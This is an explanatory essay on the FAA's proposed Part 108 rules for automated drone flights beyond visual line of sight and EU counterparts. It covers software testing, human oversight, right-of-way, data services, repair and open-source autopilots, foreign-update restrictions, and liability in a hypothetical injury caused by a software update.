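The rule could at least produce better evidence about whether marking a zone keeps drones out. Each site would report authorised and unauthorised flights every year, and the FAA could compare these figures with those from the 24 months before the application. But the new receivers would also detect flights that guards used to miss, so a fair comparison would require each site to run its receiver for several months before the restriction began. The site would also need another way to count drones that do not broadcast.

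## Who controls autonomous flight software, 2025 and 2026

The FAA proposed Part 108 on 7 August 2025 to make flight beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS) routine, so that operators would no longer need individual waivers. It would let companies flying under Part 108 cross its proposed facility zones. The drones would mostly fly themselves, with software deciding when to brake, turn and avoid other aircraft, so it matters who may write, test and change that software.

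The FAA had not issued the final rule by early December 2026. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported on 3 December that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the draft since 10 July. By law, the FAA has until 7 December to issue the rule. It had already missed an earlier deadline set by presidential order. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025) gives that deadline as 1 February 2026, while DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) gives it as 2 April. The final text may differ from the proposal.

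### What the software would have to do

According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, Part 108 would cover deliveries, farming, surveying, public safety, flight testing and recreation, at or below 400 ft in FAA-approved areas. Low-risk operators would need a permit, and those with larger fleets or heavier aircraft would need a certificate. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes a recreational permit for one drone of up to 55 lb (25 kg), flying no more than 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) from the person overseeing it. The drone would have to be a model the FAA had accepted.

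To be accepted, a drone would have to keep itself stable in bad weather or after an equipment failure, avoid conditions it was not designed for, and automatically avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. The software clause is very broad, and Pilot Institute summarises it as requiring software to function properly and dependably. Engineers can't test that until someone defines it, for example as a maximum number of missed obstacles per thousand flight hours.

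Industry standards would supply those definitions. A manufacturer would test its design against a standard the FAA had accepted, then formally declare that the drone complied. If the FAA accepted the declaration, the drone would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate.

The tests would include at least 150 flight hours to show that the drone works reliably. If a drone fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour, its chance of getting through 150 hours without a failure is

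e^(−150λ)

This falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 0.02. A test with no failures therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the drone fails less than once in 50 hours on average. The test would expose obvious faults but give little evidence about rare ones, which a manufacturer has to look for in simulations and in records from drones already in service. After a software update, the manufacturer would also have to decide how much of the old test evidence still applied.

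The proposal would make manufacturers keep test data, records of each configuration and safety data from drones in use. According to DJI's *Part 108 Can Unlock BVLOS. Let’s Make Sure It Works For Everyone*, operators would have to send manufacturers all their BVLOS flight data. DJI considers this burdensome and wants operators to report only accidents and incidents. That would keep customers' routes private, but a drone that often brakes late without hitting anything could go unreported.

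### What a person could still do

The FAA would ban joysticks for these flights. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that buttons, knobs and touchscreens could give only "simple commands such as changes in air speed, altitude, and heading". The flight coordinator, who gives these commands, would need five hours' experience with that drone model but no FAA licence. An operations supervisor would have final authority over all the operator's flights.

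A flight would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions required one. If the FAA accepted instructions without that requirement, the drone could fly with nobody watching. The instructions would also set how many drones one coordinator could oversee. The manufacturer would help decide how much human supervision its own software needed, and it would have a commercial reason to require less.

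In 2016 the FAA required that the pilot of an automated drone be able to redirect it at any moment. The EU defines a flight as autonomous when nobody can intervene, so a Part 108 flight with a coordinator who can order a climb would still be automated.

Many operators objected that the ban would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and would ground crews who now fly BVLOS by hand under waivers, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). DJI points out that police and inspection teams often switch between automatic and manual flight. Its Dock, a base station for largely automated flights, would not qualify because it keeps a pilot in the loop.

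The FAA's position makes most sense for large fleets. A coordinator watching ten delivery drones cannot fly one manually without neglecting the others, and video delay makes quick steering difficult. The position makes less sense for a crew inspecting one bridge, where the operator may have better information about the site than the software has. DJI, which sells drones to such crews, wants low-risk flights to stay under Part 107 or get a separate track within Part 108.

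### Approved data services

A drone that avoids aircraft by itself may still need help to avoid constantly encountering other drones. Under the proposal, companies called automated data service providers would compare flight plans before take-off and track whether drones follow them. An operator could hire a provider or become one.

The operator describes each flight as a block of airspace with a start and an end time. Two flights conflict if their blocks overlap in area, height and time. Suppose one operator reserves a corridor for a delivery drone from 10:00 to 10:10, between 60 and 90 metres up. Another asks to fly a survey drone across the corridor from 10:08 to 10:30, between 80 and 110 metres. The blocks overlap for two minutes in a layer 10 metres deep, so the survey operator must start later or change the drone's height. If the delivery then runs three minutes late, the provider has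 to notice the delay and warn the survey operator.

The provider can therefore delay a flight without touching the drone's firmware, and an error in the provider's software could send two drones into the same place. For this reason, the FAA would certify each provider and authorise each service separately. Providers would also have to follow rules on software versions and update notices, according to Crowell & Moring. Mondaq's *Hacker No Fly Zone* reports that operators would have their own cybersecurity duties, including a written process for protecting their software.

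### Who gives way

Small drones must currently give way to all other aircraft. The proposed change to this rule is the most contested part of Part 108, according to DroneXL (2026). More than half of roughly 3,100 public comments discussed it, according to the FAA's January notice reopening the comment period, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026).

A Part 108 drone would still have to yield to any crewed aircraft that broadcast its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative device. It would also have to yield to any crewed aircraft taking off or landing, and to all crewed aircraft in the controlled airspace around busier airports and over the most crowded areas. Otherwise, a crewed aircraft that did not broadcast its position would have to yield to the drone.

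Suppose a crop duster without ADS-B meets a survey drone over farmland. Under the proposal, the crop duster's pilot would have to give way, and that duty would determine who was at fault in a collision. But the pilot would struggle to see the drone in time. The FAA generally bars drones from transmitting ADS-B and did not design Remote ID for use by other aircraft, so the pilot could not rely on either for a warning. The drone might not detect the crop duster either, because the proposal would require equipment for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position only around busier airports and over the most crowded areas.

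The time a drone has to react depends heavily on its sensor. If the drone flies at the proposed maximum of 87 knots (45 metres per second) towards a crop duster approaching at 62 metres per second, the gap closes at 107 metres per second. A drone that picks up an ADS-B signal 4.8 km away then has 45 seconds to react, while one relying on a camera that first recognises the aircraft at 1 km has nine seconds.

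GAO's *Transforming Aviation*, a February 2026 report to Congress, examines alternatives to ADS-B reception for detecting aircraft. Cameras can confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar has a short range and is hard to move. Pilots' groups told GAO that the safest drone would combine ADS-B reception with one of these sensors, but drone companies said that extra equipment adds weight, which makes a collision more dangerous. Most of the more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers that the FAA had approved by December 2025 relied on ADS-B reception.

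A cheap portable transmitter in every crewed aircraft would solve much of the problem, but in tests the signal was weaker when the crew mounted the device in certain parts of the cockpit. Some military and police aircraft may legally fly without broadcasting, and some private pilots fear that the authorities would track them. The FAA had written a performance standard for a simpler beacon, but GAO found that no company had produced one. In January the FAA was still asking the public which alternative devices existed and how soon others could be on the market, even though its proposal relied on such devices to let pilots keep their right of way.

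The FAA wants all aircraft to eventually share their positions electronically, and expects the first parts of that system around 2035. GAO found that the FAA had not said who would build the two-way link between drones and other aircraft, or by when. GAO recommended that the FAA assign roles and set technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed. Congress wants a plan for the future airspace by May 2027, so the FAA may well open routine BVLOS flight before it settles how the aircraft will communicate.

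### U-space and its lighter version

Europe's traffic services for drones, called U-space, have been in law longer but have barely started operating. Under rules that have applied since January 2023, a member state can designate an area where drone operators must use four services from a certified company: network identification, geo-awareness, traffic information and flight authorisation. FLARM's *EASA proposes U-space Light* counts only one U-space area in the EU, and a limited one.

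FLARM, which makes collision-warning equipment and would benefit from a change, blames flight authorisation. Two companies could receive requests for the same corridor in the same second. Each would check its own records, find the corridor free and approve the flight. To prevent this, competing companies must share a record, update it in a strict order and agree what happens when one of them loses its connection. FLARM argued in 2021 that a central system would be simpler.

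The American proposal also allows competing providers, which would have to solve the same problem. GAO reports that the FAA was encouraged by trials in North Texas, where companies agreed on a common standard and ran many parts of the system themselves. But those trials involved a few willing companies in one region, which is easier than coordinating hundreds of operators across a country.

In 2026 EASA proposed letting states drop flight authorisation in quiet areas. The proposal is an addendum to NPA 2026-103, which also contains the EU's new rules for consumer drones. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a “U-space light” category*, states could do this only at low heights and outside controlled airspace, cities and complex places such as ports. Drones there would use live traffic information to stay far from other aircraft.

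EASA had reason to look for a simpler system. In its survey of 11 states, 496 of 2,486 active authorisations covered BVLOS flights, and the states reported only 89 of these as economically viable, mostly in Germany and Norway. But without prior authorisation, more depends on software during the flight. In September, four industry associations complained that EASA had said drones must "remain well clear" of other aircraft without firmly defining the phrase. A programmer would need a distance or a time, and drones programmed with different values might turn away in different encounters.

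### How the AI Act reaches a drone

Obstacle avoidance often relies on machine learning, but the EU's AI Act regulates it in drones only indirectly. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a listed product that needs an independent assessment. A C2 drone's avoidance system might meet those criteria. But for unmanned aircraft, the Act leaves most of the resulting duties to aviation law. The Commission must take the Act's requirements, such as good training data, record-keeping and human oversight, into account when it writes aviation rules on AI. Until it writes those rules, few of these duties apply directly to drone manufacturers.

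The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay affects drones less than products the Act covers directly, because drone manufacturers are waiting for the aviation rules anyway.

In November 2025, EASA proposed technical guidance on AI trustworthiness for aviation as a whole (NPA 2025-07). A developer would define the conditions in which a system should work, show that the training data covers them, and test the system on data it has not seen. If a drone learned to recognise power lines only from pictures taken in sunshine, for example, the developer could not assume that it would recognise them in fog. The guidance covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. EASA left for later the more independent AI that a drone would need to fly without a pilot. EU law already bars autonomous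 flight from the open category, so this gap mainly affects professional operators.

### Four claims to the same code

Manufacturers have the best claim to control testing. Only they can test a change on every version of the aircraft they have sold, which matters because a change to obstacle avoidance can also affect stability, braking and battery life. They can then send the change to the whole fleet within days, but this can also spread mistakes, as when DJI had to withdraw its Washington update in 2015. A manufacturer can also remove a safety function for business reasons, or stop supporting a model that people still fly.

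People under a flight path never chose the drone or accepted its terms of use. A regulator can protect them by setting a minimum standard and grounding a dangerous model, and unlike a manufacturer, it is accountable to the public. Regulators are weaker on expertise and speed. The FAA began work on BVLOS rules in 2021, and under Part 108 it would depend on industry's standards and manufacturers' declarations. Rout and Kumar found that regulators can also do little to make a drone already in flight obey a new restriction.

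Owners want to repair their drones and sometimes to improve them. A farmer whose drone stops working after its maker goes bankrupt can keep using it only by repairing it. Independent researchers also find flaws that a manufacturer has missed or denied, such as DJI's unencrypted DroneID. American copyright law normally forbids breaking a digital lock on software, but current exemptions permit it for repairing consumer devices and for good-faith security research. The repair exemption covers restoring a device to its specifications, but not adding new abilities.

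Part 108 would let operators replace a propeller freely but require them to make other repairs and alterations by the manufacturer's approved process. This would guard against changes, such as to the avoidance code, that could invalidate the manufacturer's tests. It would also let the manufacturer decide which repairs are possible and perhaps what they cost. A fairer version might require the manufacturer to publish repair instructions and support each model for a stated number of years.

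The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will apply in full from December 2027, and the European Commission expects it to cover a large majority of drones on the EU market. Manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally of at least five years, but the Act will not require them to keep improving how a drone flies.

Anyone can inspect the code of open-source autopilots such as ArduPilot and PX4, and its maintenance does not end if a company fails. If one manufacturer finds a fault in the code that estimates a drone's position, every other user can adopt the correction. But public code is safer only if competent people read it. Even they cannot judge a particular drone from the code alone, because its behaviour also depends on its sensors, weight and hundreds of settings. A buyer cannot easily tell whether the program in the drone matches the one on the project's website.

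### When the user compiles the code

ArduPilot uses version 3 of the GNU General Public License, so a company that sells a consumer drone with ArduPilot must offer the software's source code and normally the information needed to install a modified version. PX4 uses a BSD licence, which allows a company to keep its changes secret and lock the drone. A law requiring tamper-proof firmware would therefore be much harder to reconcile with ArduPilot's licence than with PX4's.

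Both licences disclaim liability, but a company that sells a finished drone still has a manufacturer's duties, because it chose the code, combined it with the hardware and put its name on the product.

If a hobbyist compiles open-source flight code and loads it onto a home-built drone, there may be no manufacturer in the legal sense, and the EU's product rules exempt such drones. The Cyber Resilience Act and the new Product Liability Directive both exclude open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity, although organisations that support such software for commercial use have some lighter security duties. The hobbyist alone is responsible for choosing the settings and testing the result.

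However, the new directive can treat a repair shop that installs modified code for paying customers as the manufacturer if the change is substantial and the original manufacturer did not control it. This seems right, because the shop profits from the change and can test it.

Part 108 does not obviously provide for software that hobbyists modify themselves. A company could declare a drone that runs PX4, just as it could declare one that runs its own code, but someone who then compiled a new version would be flying an undeclared design. According to Pilot Institute, only qualified manufacturers and accredited educational institutions could get permits to test unaccepted designs in flight. Independent developers could still test drones within sight under the existing rules, but they would find it difficult to test the long flights for which autonomy matters most.

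### Foreign manufacturers and their updates

A manufacturer that can update a million drones could also disable them or make them collect data, and some governments fear that a foreign state might force it to. The Part 108 proposal would accept drones only from the United States or from countries with a suitable airworthiness agreement. DJI points out that no such agreement yet covers drones, so every foreign manufacturer would be excluded, however safe its software. DJI wants the FAA to judge the evidence for each model instead.

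On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, added foreign-made drones and critical components, including flight controllers, to its Covered List of equipment it considers a national security risk. New models on the list cannot get the FCC approval they need to be sold in the United States. Shops may still sell models the FCC had already approved, and owners may still fly them.

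In January 2026 the FCC granted an exemption until 1 January 2027 to drones and components that are on a list vetted by the Pentagon or that meet the government's "Buy American" standard, which generally requires 65 per cent domestic content by cost. The Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can also clear other products. The restriction depends on where a drone or component was made, so it may affect an American company that buys its flight controllers abroad. Open-source code written by foreigners is not equipment that needs radio approval.

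FCC rules restrict changes to approved equipment, including firmware updates, once it is on the Covered List. The FCC's engineering office issued a temporary waiver, initially until 1 January 2027, so that manufacturers could keep existing drones working and fix security flaws. Owners of foreign drones therefore depend on both the FCC and the manufacturer for updates. Blocking updates would stop malicious ones but also leave known flaws unfixed in drones that people may still lawfully fly.

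The EU has so far chosen to study the risk. The European Commission plans a joint assessment of the supply chain for drones' digital components and a "Trusted Drone" label based on independent checks. The label would help a police force choose a drone, but it would not restrict software updates to unlabelled drones.

Export controls restrict software sent abroad. The American and EU lists both cover drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least half an hour if they can also take off and fly stably in gusts of 25 knots (46 km/h). The lists also cover some software designed for these drones, so a company may need a licence to send an update abroad. These controls generally don't apply to code that anyone can download, so a government can restrict a company's private autopilot much more easily than a published one with the same abilities.

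### An update and an injury

Suppose a manufacturer receives complaints that its drone keeps stopping for leaves. It releases an update that requires a higher confidence level before the drone brakes. The old version recognised a person on a ladder from 25 metres away, but the new one does so only within 15 metres.

The drone flies at 12 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 3.6 metres to react and 12² / (2 × 5) = 14.4 metres to brake, or 18 metres in all. With the old version it would have stopped 7 metres short. With the new one it has only 11.4 metres left for braking, so it hits a worker on a ladder at

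√(12² − 2 × 5 × 11.4) ≈ 5.5 metres per second

which is about 20 km/h. The worker falls and breaks an arm.

Under current American rules, investigators would first look at the pilot, who must keep a Part 107 drone in sight and avoid endangering people. But a pilot who expected the drone to start braking about 21 metres away would have had little more than half a second to notice that it hadn't and brake by hand in time. The worker could also sue the manufacturer under state law. The old version would be powerful evidence because it shows that a safer design was possible, though the manufacturer could reply that sudden stops caused accidents too.

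If the manufacturer had declared the model safe for flights over people, the FAA could withdraw its acceptance of that declaration after finding that the updated drone no longer complied. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, the FAA normally gives the manufacturer 30 days' notice of a proposed withdrawal, but it can act without that notice in an emergency.

Under Part 108 as proposed, the flight coordinator could hardly be blamed for failing to steer, because the rule would prohibit joystick control. Attention would shift to the operator, which would have to show that it had followed the manufacturer's instructions and kept the drone away from known hazards. The manufacturer's configuration records should show which version was flying and which tests supported it. The data service would probably bear no responsibility, since it keeps aircraft apart and has no information about ladders.

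A manufacturer's declaration of compliance would matter to the FAA and might help the worker in court, but a court could still find the operator partly at fault, for instance if the operator had ignored a safety bulletin. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* therefore goes too far in arguing that a manufacturer assumes full liability once it has declared compliance. If the FCC's waiver had expired, a foreign manufacturer might also need permission to send a correction to drones already in use.

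**In the EU**, the manufacturer may update a drone only if the drone still meets the requirements of its class. Classes C1 to C3 do not require obstacle avoidance, so weakening it might not breach a specific requirement, though authorities could still act against an unsafe product. The worker might claim first against the drone's operator. In Germany, for example, the keeper of an aircraft is liable for injuries it causes, even if the keeper is not at fault.

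A claim against the manufacturer would depend on when it put the drone on the market. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects in updates under its control. For an older drone, the manufacturer could argue under the 1985 directive that the defect did not exist when it first supplied the drone. Someone injured by an older drone could therefore have a much weaker claim than someone injured by a newer one, even if the same update caused both injuries. The AI Act would not compensate either person, and the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

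Suppose instead that the drone's owner, a hobbyist, had compiled an open-source autopilot with a less cautious setting copied from an online forum. The volunteers who wrote the program had published a safer default, and their licence disclaimed liability. The company that made the circuit board had no part in the change. In both the United States and the EU, the worker's main claim would probably be against the hobbyist, whose ability to pay might depend on having insurance.
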